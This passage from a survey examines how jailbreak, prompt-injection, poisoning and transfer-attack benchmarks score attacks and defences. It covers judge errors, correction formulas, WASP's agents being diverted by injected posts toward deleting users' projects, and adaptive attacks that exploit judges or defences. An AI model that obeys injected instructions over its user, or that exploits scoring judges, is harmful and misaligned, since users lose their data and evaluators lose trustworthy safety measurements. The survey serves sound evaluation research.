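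The two studies sampled replies differently. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT's small trained model had counted as harmful, and the accuracy test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. This filter removed the plain refusals that most judges recognise and kept the harmless replies that had misled one judge. Attacks that keep trying until a judge reports a success select replies in much the same way, so the near-chance results show a real problem for them. The results don't show how well judges do on ordinary replies.

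Best-of-N is such an attack. It makes up to 10,000 random variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that people confirmed. The correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the replies the judge rejected, some of which may have been real successes.

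The paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged replies are actually harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 30% with one reply to 83% with five. Adding judges was less useful, because for some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

### Attacks that exploit the judge

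Some attacks use a judge's scores to guide their search, which can lead them to replies that the judge overrates. GCG-REINFORCE, for example, adds this feedback to the gradient attack GCG. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how well JailJudge, another automated judge, separated harmful from harmless replies by Llama-3.1-8B. JailJudge scored 0.64 for GCG and 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across several attacks, human raters did not consistently find the replies more harmful after further optimisation.

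Mazeika and colleagues therefore forbid attackers to optimise against HarmBench's final judge and provide a second judge for development. On the labelled replies, the development judge made 51 errors and the final judge made 41, but they shared only 26. An attack that exploits one of the development judge's errors would therefore often fail against the final judge. Because many errors are still shared, using separate judges reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

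Nasr and colleagues warn that automated raters are vulnerable to adversarial examples and reward hacking because they are machine-learning models. In reward hacking, an attack earns a high score without reaching its real goal. When they re-tested twelve defences, they manually checked all attacks to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring. That check suits researchers who claim that defences fail, because false successes would undermine their claim. Developers who claim that a defence works have more reason to check the replies that the rater counted as failed attacks.

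Judges can miss many real successes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of replies could increase the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate changes to the replies made some judges accept every harmful one as safe. A defence that changes how a model writes could therefore lower the measured attack success rate without making the model safer.

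### Comparing success rates

Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that a judge will report on average:

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60% if TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second.

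There is some evidence of this problem in practice. One group of researchers found that two kinds of judge often mistook a particular safe reply by Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely saw with other models. If people label a random sample of replies from each system, a benchmark can estimate both error rates and correct the result:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

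For the two systems above, this gives (46 − 16)/60 and (60 − 30)/60, both 50%. Unlike multiplying by precision, it also accounts for missed successes.

Studies also differ in what they count as a success. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG against the same Llama 2 model. But their attack generated 392 replies per request, from which a scoring model picked the most harmful, while GCG got only one reply. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the suffixes it produces as it runs.

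They also found that sampling many replies to an undisguised request, as Nguyen and colleagues had done, may work nearly as well as the best jailbreaks. They sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests without a jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each, using highly random settings. The judge counted at least one reply as a successful attack for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, the best had scored 88% on this model with a similar number of attempts, though with a different judge.

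The request set behind that 83% includes questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully, so the figure does not mean the model gave dangerous help with most of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. If answering the requests would do no harm, the success rate is not meaningful, whichever judge is used.

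Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens the model generated could shift attack success rates by up to 30% when success was judged by checking for refusal phrases. HarmBench fixes the number of generated tokens at 512.

### Diverting an agent or completing the attack

When the target is an agent, software can often check whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance whether a project has been deleted. But an agent may start to follow an injected instruction and then fail to finish. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measures both whether the agent starts to follow the instruction and whether the attacker's goal is met. It runs the tests on working copies of GitLab (a code-sharing site) and a Reddit-like forum. The attacker can write posts, comments or issue reports but can't alter the sites themselves. The 21 goals include deleting the user's project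 and changing the email address on their account.

A language-model judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions to decide whether the attack diverted it. Fixed rules check whether the attacker's goal and the user's task were completed. Each row in the table covers 84 test cases. "Instruction hierarchy" means developers trained the model to give text from web pages less authority than the user's instructions.

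| Agent | Diverted (%) | Attacker's goal completed (%) | User's task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-4o with a defensive prompt | 17 | 0 | 87 |
| GPT-4o-mini with instruction hierarchy | 54 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 4 | 61 |
| o1 with instruction hierarchy | 86 | 17 | 70 |

Attackers diverted GPT-4o-mini in more than half of the cases, but it never completed an attack, so it would look perfectly secure if only completed attacks counted. It also completed only 30% of its users' tasks. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a more capable agent that was just as easily diverted would complete more of the attacks.

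The choice of measure also affects which attack looks stronger. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instructions hidden in a link diverted the agent in 81% of cases but never achieved the attacker's goal. Plain-text instructions diverted it in 26% of cases and achieved the goal in 7%. Each figure comes from only 42 cases, so 7% is three successes, but o1 showed the same pattern, with links achieving the goal in 10% of cases and plain text in 24%.

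The completion rate better estimates the harm an attacker could do to users of that agent. The diversion rate is a better warning for a developer who plans to put a stronger model into the same product, though it depends on a judge that can make mistakes.

### Averaging over attacks or taking the worst case

Averaging over attacks, which Carlini criticised in DeepSec, can be just as misleading for jailbreaks. In Souly and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, the average score over all 37 jailbreaks was below 0.25. The best single jailbreak scored 0.74, and picking the best jailbreak for each request gave 0.95.

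The 0.95 applies to an attacker who can try all 37 jailbreaks and recognise the best answer. This is the relevant case for claims that a model resists known jailbreaks. For language models, however, worst-case scoring also selects the judge's mistakes, which accumulate over many jailbreaks as they do over repeated attempts. If a benchmark uses worst-case scores, people therefore need to check at least a sample of the winning replies.

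### False alarms, usefulness and stability

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a defence also needs a score for how well the model still serves ordinary users. In *WASP*, both GPT-4o with the defensive prompt and GPT-4o-mini prevented every attack from being completed, but the user's task was also completed in 87% of cases with GPT-4o and 30% with GPT-4o-mini.

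Filters need a separate measure of false alarms. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked like ordinary text, so a filter could not catch them without also blocking much more harmless material. Even a filter that wrongly flags only 2% of harmless pages will interrupt 64% of tasks that involve reading fifty such pages, if its errors are independent. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller set of results for its web-agent filter, covering detection, false alarms, the agent's usefulness, speed and adaptive attacks.

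Scores can also change over time. The success of the federated-learning backdoors fluctuated between training rounds, which an average would hide, so a benchmark that tests a changing system should report the spread as well. The judge can change too. Mazeika and colleagues released a judge that anyone can run, partly because a company may update or withdraw a closed model without warning. A benchmark that switches judges can run the old and new ones on the same stored replies to measure how much of the change in scores comes from the judge.

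## How the order of attacks and defences changes

A stricter setting can raise or lower all the scores together, or change which attack or defence comes first. Both happened in the invented example near the beginning. A company choosing between two defences mainly needs the order to be right, while someone judging whether an attack is a practical danger needs the scores themselves.

A large shared drop in robustness can also change a ranking that combines robustness with other qualities. *Beyond Accuracy* compared its image classifiers under its usual attacks and under AutoAttack. The two robustness rankings broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.64. But under AutoAttack, average robust accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.04 and its standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03, while adversarially trained models still reached 0.6 to 0.7. The study's overall score depends on how many standard deviations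 a model lies from the average, so robustness outweighed everything else and adversarially robust models took all of the top five places.

### Measuring a change of order

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, shows how well two orders agree. For every pair of attacks, one checks whether both tests put the same attack ahead. If C pairs are in the same order, D pairs are in opposite orders and there are n attacks, then

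$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1. In the calculations here, a tie counts as neither an agreement nor a disagreement.

Schwarzschild and colleagues re-tested four older poisoning attacks. In the rebuilt original settings, feature collision came first (92%), followed by convex polytope (88%), the clean-label backdoor (86%) and the hidden-trigger backdoor (69%). The table shows whether each of the six pairs of attacks kept its order in the standardised CIFAR-10 tests.

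| Pair (original leader first) | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unseen network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, convex polytope | reversed | tie | same |
| Feature collision, clean-label | same | same | same |
| Feature collision, hidden-trigger | same | reversed | reversed |
| Convex polytope, clean-label | same | same | reversed |
| Convex polytope, hidden-trigger | same | reversed | reversed |
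| Clean-label, hidden-trigger | reversed | reversed | reversed |
| **τ** | (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 | (2 − 3)/6 = −0.17 | (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33 |

The original order seems almost useless for predicting the standardised one, but this evidence is weak. A random order of four attacks would give a τ of 0.33 or more in 9 of 24 cases. Many of the gaps are also within sampling error. The top three attacks in the original settings were only 6 points apart, with standard errors of about 3 points each. In the transfer test on a known network, neither reversed pair differs by as much as two standard errors. From scratch, all four attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, so they can hardly be ranked.

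The appendix gives different transfer figures, which would raise the first coefficient to 0.67 and leave the second at −0.17. On TinyImageNet, the coefficients are 0.83 for both transfer tests and 0.50 from scratch, so the original order changed much less there.

The clean-label backdoor and convex polytope performed equally well in the original settings, but against a known network the clean-label backdoor succeeded 5% of the time and convex polytope 33%, a change too large to be chance. The comparison is not quite fair, because the clean-label backdoor was designed for models trained from scratch. The order of the attacks also depends on the number of poisons. Convex polytope beat feature collision with 25 poisons, but with 250 it succeeded 49% of the time and feature collision 93%.

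### Giving transfer attacks equal effort

Many transfer attacks use input augmentation, which computes each gradient on a randomly altered copy of the picture so that the attack depends less on the surrogate model's peculiarities. Averaging the gradients over several copies usually works better but takes more computation.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, tested 23 attacks against 11 defences on ImageNet. They found that some earlier papers had reported a newer attack beating older ones after giving the newer attack several copies of the picture per step and the older ones only one. For example, VT, a 2021 attack that adds random noise, succeeded 68.62% of the time with 20 copies. DI, a 2019 attack that resizes and pads the picture, succeeded 65.38% of the time with one copy but 76.46% with 20. DI also beat the other three later attacks of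 this kind when all of them used equal numbers of copies. Zhao and colleagues considered only about half of the comparisons in earlier papers fair.

The number of steps can also favour one attack over another. Attacks that carry momentum from one step to the next did best within about ten steps and could then get worse, while most other kinds were still improving. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend plotting success against the number of steps.

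Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. Like the earlier benchmark, theirs used ResNet-50 as the main surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and Inception-v3 as one of the victims. Yet the two benchmarks disagree about four well-known augmentation attacks:

| Success against Inception-v3 (%) | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
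|---|---|---|
| DI (resizing and padding) | 69.8 | 57.1 |
| TI (shifting) | 63.0 | 38.9 |
| SI (scaling pixel values) | 61.8 | 52.1 |
| Admix (mixing in another picture) | 53.4 | 67.7 |

The rank correlation is −0.33, and Admix moves from last place to first. The number of copies is a likely reason. Zhao and colleagues gave every attack five copies. Wang and colleagues list a common budget, step size and number of steps but no common number of copies, and Admix normally uses several. Wang and colleagues also added momentum to these attacks and ran 10 steps instead of 50. A benchmark whose settings are described as unified can therefore still give some attacks more computation than others.

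Wang and colleagues also found that many later attacks do worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM, their version of VT, succeeded 52.7% of the time on average, and 10 of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it scored lower. DEM, an early extension of DI, averaged 68.1%, and 7 of the 15 augmentation attacks listed after it scored lower. But unfair comparisons don't explain all of the apparent progress. The newest augmentation attack, OPS, averaged 91.2% and beat all the others in its category on every victim except the surrogate.

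The choice of victim models can also reverse the order of two attacks. DI beat TI on all eight undefended models. But against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, TI succeeded 32.3% of the time and DI 19.9%.

Attacks with the same perturbation budget can differ in visibility. Zhao and colleagues used the same ε for all their attacks, but almost all of the transfer attacks altered pictures more visibly than PGD did. The attacks that transferred best were often the easiest to see, especially those that use a trained network to generate the changes. A classifier trained to recognise which attack had altered a picture identified these network-based attacks with perfect accuracy. A benchmark that penalised visible changes might well rank them near the bottom.

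### Stronger baselines

The benchmark TA-Bench shows the difference between a shift and a reversal within one study. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) implemented more than 30 transfer attacks and reported the victim models' accuracy on the attacked images, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

Many papers fed attacked pictures directly to the victim model, although deployed classifiers usually resize and crop pictures first. Adding these steps raised the victims' average accuracy against a simple gradient attack from 86.16% to 87.79%, so earlier papers had slightly overstated the danger. A shift of less than 2 points could reorder attacks that are nearly tied, but it can't explain large reversals.

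Changing the baseline had a much larger effect. Many papers had shown that a new idea improved a simple gradient attack. Li and colleagues built a stronger baseline by combining random noise, dropped patches, resizing, shifting and momentum, then tested whether the new ideas still improved it. The table shows the results for four methods that retrain the surrogate, all using ResNet-50.

| Victims' accuracy (%), lower means a stronger attack | With the simple attack | With the combined attack |
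|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 87.79 | 35.70 |
| RFA | 47.49 | 43.00 |
| DRA | 48.55 | 51.10 |
| MoreBayesian | 63.40 | 27.09 |
| LGV | 74.84 | 31.82 |

With the simple attack, RFA and DRA look best by a wide margin. With the combined attack, both do worse than an unmodified surrogate, and the rank correlation between the two rankings of the four methods is −0.33. The poisoning example had the same coefficient, but the evidence here is much better because Li and colleagues tested 5,000 pictures on nine victims, so chance can't explain gaps of this size.

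MoreBayesian is Li and colleagues' own method, which is a reason for some caution, but the 2026 benchmark also ranks it first among attacks that combine several surrogates. DRA, by contrast, leads its category in that benchmark, with an average success rate of 86.4%. The 2026 test used a simpler momentum attack, so DRA might lose its lead with a stronger one. But the test also allowed pixel changes twice as large and included defended models, and either could explain the difference.

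Attacks that alter the gradient calculation had the same problem. NAA, which targets the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's answer, lowered average accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65% when added to the simple attack. When added to the combined attack, it raised accuracy slightly, from 42.42% to 42.60%. Three other methods, VT, IR and TAIG, compute many gradients per step, but each did worse than a plain baseline that used the same augmentation and number of gradient calculations. Their earlier success apparently came from averaging gradients rather than from the ideas proposed in their papers.

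### AttackBench and the effect of software

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, controls the attacker's effort directly by counting passes through each victim model and stopping the attack after 2,000. Every prediction and every gradient calculation counts as a pass. The benchmark also keeps the best altered picture the attack finds, whereas many programs return only the last one.

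The benchmark then scores each attack over all perturbation budgets at once. As ε grows, a model's robust accuracy falls from its ordinary accuracy towards zero. A better attack makes this curve fall sooner, so the area A under the curve is smaller. For comparison, AttackBench takes the smallest successful change that any of its attacks found for each picture and treats these changes as the work of one ideal attack. The optimality score is

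$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{ideal}}}$$

where ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the ideal attack brings accuracy down to zero. An attack that matches the ideal one scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

In an invented example, a model has an ordinary accuracy of 90%, and the ideal attack lowers it in a straight line to zero at ε₀ = 10. The area under that line is 4.5. Another attack lowers accuracy in a straight line to only 45% at the same point, so the area is 6.75. The rectangle ρε₀ has an area of 9, so the second attack scores (9 − 6.75)/(9 − 4.5), or 50%.

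Cinà and colleagues averaged these scores over five CIFAR-10 models and, separately, over four ImageNet models. The 102 attacks they count are implementations of 20 distinct attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the inventors' own code. Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more from each other than different attacks did.

The most striking case is APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD that AutoAttack uses. Under a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, its original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default, instead of the original's one. The benchmark looks for the smallest change that fools the model by running APGD at one budget after another, and the extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before the search reached the smaller budgets.

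The ART version may therefore be correctly implemented. Its default was unsuitable for a test with this cap, and a higher cap would presumably narrow the gap. AttackBench ran every attack with its default settings, which shows what an ordinary user would get but not how well the attack can perform. A researcher who ranks APGD by the ART result would conclude that the attack is poor.

Using the inventors' code for an attack doesn't reliably give the best results. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% under the ℓ2 limit, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9%. The two optimise different loss functions by default. Some versions of two attacks computed two gradients when one was enough, so they used up their allowance of passes faster. Three programs crashed under certain conditions.

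In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that a certificate of robustness may be worthless if the attack behind it was badly implemented. AttackBench scores each attack against an ideal attack, which is only the best of those in the pool, so every existing score falls if somebody adds a much better one. The benchmark also covers only gradient-based attacks and does not adapt them to each defence.

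### Do image defences change places?

The ranking of defences can also change with the attack. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of ten defences, ordinary PGD succeeded least often against DiffPure. Against CDA, an attack that uses a trained generator, DiffPure ranked fourth, and NRP, another purifying defence, rose from sixth to first. The table shows some of the results, along with each defence's errors on unaltered images.

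| Share of pictures misclassified (%) | No attack | PGD | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 8.3 | 13.1 | 62.0 |
| Feature denoising with adversarial training | 18.6 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
| Adversarial training | 22.2 | 22.1 | 26.0 |
| NRP | 9.8 | 78.9 | 3.9 |

Over all ten defences, the rank correlation between the PGD and CDA results is 0.44. Most pairs of defences keep their order, but the best defence against PGD does badly against CDA. Zhao and colleagues think that such defences are tailored to the kind of perturbation used in designing them. DiffPure removes fine-grained noise well, while NRP learned to remove broader patterns like those that CDA produces. That would also help explain why NRP made fewer errors on images perturbed by CDA than on clean ones.

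DiffPure's win against PGD also depends on the scoring rule. PGD did not raise the error rate of either adversarially trained model, but it raised DiffPure's by almost 5 percentage points. DiffPure still came first because it makes fewer errors without an attack. If the benchmark had counted only errors caused by the attack, both adversarially trained models would have ranked above DiffPure.

The reversal between NRP and DiffPure did not recur in the 2026 benchmark, which includes CDA under the name CDTP. Wang and colleagues report that CDTP succeeded 70.8% of the time against NRP and 32.5% against DiffPure. For another generator attack, DSVA, they found 15.3% against NRP and 46.9% against DiffPure. The order of the defences evidently changes from one attack to another, but a single benchmark isn't enough to establish which defence works better against which attack.

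The order of defences can also depend on the perturbation budget, since one defence may be more robust to small changes and another to large ones. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences with an area score similar to AttackBench's. The score measures how close each defence's curve comes to the best robustness that any defence in the pool achieved at each budget. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on a single ε, but a defence can raise its score at budgets that a particular user doesn't care about.

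### Language-model defences under static and adaptive attack

In the prompt-injection tests described earlier, Nasr and colleagues and He and colleagues each reported static and adaptive results for the same defences on two models. The table gives the rank correlation between the two kinds of result for the seven defences added to each model in the first study and the seven compared on each model in the second.

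| Study and model | Attack success, static (%) | Attack success, adaptive (%) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 to 28 | 71 to 99 | 0.57 |
| Nasr and colleagues, MetaSecAlign | 0 to 6 | 64 to 99 | 0.19 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 4.5 to 45.7 | 25.0 to 57.5 | 0.48 |
| He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1 to 23.1 | 10.0 to 35.0 | −0.33 |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the defences kept much of their static-test order under the adaptive attack, and PIGuard and MELON remained the best two. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same two defences went from the lowest attack success rates to the highest, while Prompt Sandwiching moved from fourth place to first.

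These coefficients are rough. A random order of seven defences would give −0.33 or lower about one time in five, and He and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on only 40 cases. Still, the 25-point gap between PIGuard and Prompt Sandwiching on Llama-3.1-8B is nearly three standard errors, so at least that reversal is probably real. Nasr and colleagues' warning against ranking defences by their figures applies to the first two rows.

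In other studies, the scores move closer together. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested an agent based on Vicuna-7B, against which the original attack succeeded 56% of the time. Adversarial fine-tuning cut this to 12%, and several other defences helped less. Against a fine-tuned agent based on Llama 3, the original attack succeeded only 9% of the time before any defence was added. Yet adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both agents, so the large differences under the original attack were a poor guide to safety under adaptive attack.

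A ranking of defences under adaptive attack also depends on how well the attack is adapted to each defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) ran three attacks against eight defences on Gemini 2.0. In eight of the 24 combinations, the adaptive version did worse than the ordinary one. Some defences could therefore rank too high because the adaptation failed.

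*AttriGuard* (2026) proposes a defence that checks whether an agent's action follows from the user's request. It also re-tests the three rival defences that had done best under static attack, this time against an adaptive attacker. Giving the attacker a larger budget raised its success against the rivals but not against AttriGuard. This is better evidence than a static score, but the people who designed the test also designed the defence, so they had an interest in the result. The attacks that still succeeded against AttriGuard had goals that could pass as a sensible step in the user's task, so AttriGuard would probably do worse on a benchmark with more goals of that kind.

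The order can also depend on what else the benchmark measures. Progent, the defence outside the model that withstood one handmade adaptive attack, would rank high if the benchmark measured only attack success. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that Progent cut the share of tasks completed in a simulated workspace from 56.3% to 28.5%. No attack on that workspace succeeded even without a defence, so in this test Progent made the agent less useful without preventing any attacks.

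The order can change even within one model family. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness had improved in some respects and worsened in others, and that the results varied by category of harm. Part of the difference came from how often the models refused requests, but under persuasion attacks a gap remained among the prompts that the models answered. The study recommends testing each version separately for each category, since a newer model is not necessarily more robust to the attack a particular user fears.

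## Keeping results comparable while testing harder

Designers can run stricter settings alongside the published one. The usual methods take computing time or expert labour, or make the benchmark less open, and each can mislead readers in a different way.

### Reproduce the published result, then change one setting

The designer first re-runs the original test. If the result matches the published one, the designer then changes one setting per run, so any change in the score has a known cause. Schwarzschild and colleagues used this method to trace a drop in one poisoning attack's score, from 92% to 4%, to the victim model.

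Often the original test can't be re-run. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) looked for image defences to benchmark and found 211 suitable papers with public code. After a few hours' effort on the code, they could reproduce only 46, mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Tests of models that a company runs on its own servers are even harder to repeat, since the company may have replaced the version the original paper tested.

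If five settings each have a published and a stricter version, changing one at a time takes six runs and testing every combination takes 32. The six-run plan misses effects that appear only when two settings change together. In Boreiko and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the perplexity filter stopped the strongest attack until they adapted the attack to it. A designer who never combined the filter with the adapted attack would have thought the filter almost perfect. A seventh run with all the stricter settings would catch many such cases.

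### A fixed core test with a stricter track

Another design runs every entry through the same fixed test and adds a second track with adaptive attackers, much as RobustBench supplements AutoAttack with outside evaluations. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) does this for agents that browse the web. The fixed attacker uses a default pop-up and landing page and has no knowledge of the defence. The adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds and starts afresh for each page and each defence. The stricter results stay comparable because every defence faces the same limits, but 10 rounds is far fewer than the hundreds of queries in some of the tests described earlier.

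The fixed track eventually stops separating good models from bad ones. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a stock injection template succeeded between 0.4% and 5.0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A handmade adaptive attack did only slightly better, at 2.1% to 5.6%, and *AgentDyn* concludes that attacks have fallen behind defences. *SIR* (2026) suggests that the attackers may have been too weak. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fixed template never worked and two automated attackers reached at most 14%, but an attacker that learned from its own failures succeeded on 28% of tasks. The figures can't be compared directly because the models and tasks differ, but a stricter track with a weak attacker may tell readers little more than the fixed one.

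Researchers also tend to test their own defence and its rivals unequally. *RATION* (2026) presents a defence for agents and keeps the scoring constant by using the original benchmark's judge throughout. But it optimises adaptive attacks only against its own defence, which saves money but, as the paper warns, may make the rival defences look stronger than they are. Even though this bias favours the rivals, the adaptive results can't be used to rank the defences.

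### Several threat models instead of one score

A benchmark can also report a grid, with one result for each combination of attacker and setting. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared jailbreaks that use a single message with jailbreaks spread over a conversation. The two success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for 8 of 15 models. Moving from a single message to a conversation raised the rate from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, but lowered it by 34.7 points for Nova Lite. Averaging the two rates would hide these differences.

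The user's task can affect results as much as the attacker does. *AutoDojo* labels its tasks by how precisely the user's request specifies what the agent should do. Defences held up best when the request was precise, and attack success rose sharply when the user left choices to material that an attacker could edit, such as by asking the agent to follow the steps in an email. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) goes further and treats the attacker's model, the software around the defended model, the scenario, the stored state and the search budget as parts of the measurement.

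A grid soon requires a lot of testing, and the result in each cell becomes less certain. With 600 test cases, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. If the designer divides those cases evenly among 12 cells, each cell has 50 cases and a standard error of about 7 points. Anyone who searches all 12 cells for the largest difference will also find some differences that are due to chance. It is better to choose in advance a few combinations that match actual decisions, such as whether to let an agent read email from strangers.

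Results from many settings can also be summarised by cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tests four leading models under identical conditions and ranks their safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably. This avoids an arbitrary cap on attempts, but the cost depends on the attacker's skill and falls as attacks improve, so old and new figures aren't directly comparable.

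### Renewing or withholding attacks

A benchmark can keep some of its test cases secret to stop developers from training on them. But outsiders then can't check whether those cases are fair or whether the judge scored them correctly. The secrecy also doesn't last, because a company that runs its own model can see every prompt a tester sends.

The alternative is to write new attacks for each defence, which AutoDojo automates using only the success or failure of each attempt. This method doesn't always produce a harder test. *APEX* (2026), which presents another agent defence, tried AutoDojo with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it barely improved on the original attacks, so it left AutoDojo out of the reported stress tests. The paper discloses this, but a table with the result would have been more useful because later readers could have seen how weak the attacker was.

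New attacks also make it harder to track progress over time. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that without a shared structure, nobody can distinguish an improvement in the models from a change in the attacks. Running both the old and new attacks on a few unchanged models helps separate the two. Suppose those models fail 10% of the old tests and 30% of the new ones. A newer model that fails 20% of the new tests is probably an improvement, even though 20% is higher than the older models' 10% on the old tests.

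### Simple problems or realistic ones

Schwinn and colleagues and Rando and colleagues published position papers on language-model robustness in early 2025. They largely agree about what has gone wrong.

Schwinn and colleagues describe a typical jailbreak test as a chain of steps. Researchers collect harmful requests, optimise the attack for a substitute goal such as an agreeable opening sentence, and have another language model judge whether the reply is harmful. A small change to any step, such as a new version of the judge, can alter the result. Schwinn and colleagues want some papers to study simpler problems. One is to make a model use slurs, which software can detect far more easily than harm in general. Another is to train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a hidden trigger. Because a working input is known to exist, a failed search must be due to a weakness in the attack.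 They also favour open models, shared leaderboards and attacks with public code.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Limits on how much an attack may change an image keep its correct label the same, but jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because a dangerous reply is wrong whatever the prompt was. They distinguish papers that reveal real vulnerabilities from papers that advance scientific understanding, and want researchers to state each paper's purpose. For scientific work, they too recommend formal, narrow problems.

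The two papers differ on how much simple problems can achieve. Rando and colleagues think a standard toy problem for prompt injection is inherently difficult to create, because an attacker can write anything and may act over several steps. They also note that robustness to small image changes is still largely unsolved after a decade of work on a clearly defined problem. That weakens the hope that clear definitions will lead to robust models, but it also supports part of Schwinn and colleagues' case, because without shared rules researchers could not have seen how slow progress was.

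Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that progress on simplified problems may not carry over to real systems, which is the main objection to their proposal. For example, people discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models, a weakness that automatic attacks had missed.

*Claudini* (2026) offers a partial test of this dispute. AI agents developed attack algorithms on a very simple task, making a language model produce ten random tokens. Without further development, the best algorithm then succeeded in all 50 test cases of prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. Here a simple, measurable problem did lead to a better attack on a defended model, although the injection only had to make the model output one harmless word.

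In the same study, however, an agent running GPT-5.5 noticed that it could start its search from the target tokens. This shortcut gave the lowest error of any method on the simple task, but against MetaSecAlign it did worse than the best tuned older method. A score on a simple problem is therefore useful evidence about an attack algorithm, but claims about real systems need a separate test on a realistic task.

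Schwinn and colleagues were too pessimistic in thinking that language models were unlikely to see a wave of outside re-tests like the one that had exposed weaknesses in so many image defences. They expected few researchers to have the money or the incentive. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues published their re-tests of twelve defences. Few groups could easily repeat a project of that size, though, so the concern about cost remains valid.

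### Can AI agents do the adaptive testing?

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can adapt attacks to image defences, work that Tramèr and colleagues had thought only people could do. It includes 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. For each defence, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working version of the classifier, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images. The agent has to return altered images within the budget, with no limit on time or computation.

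Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the robust accuracy of every defence. To summarise the results in a single number, they count the defences whose robust accuracy is less than half their ordinary accuracy. They also split the work into four steps and recorded for how many of the 51 real defences each agent completed each step.

| Defences completed, of 51 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
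|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence and read its class scores | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Get usable gradients | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
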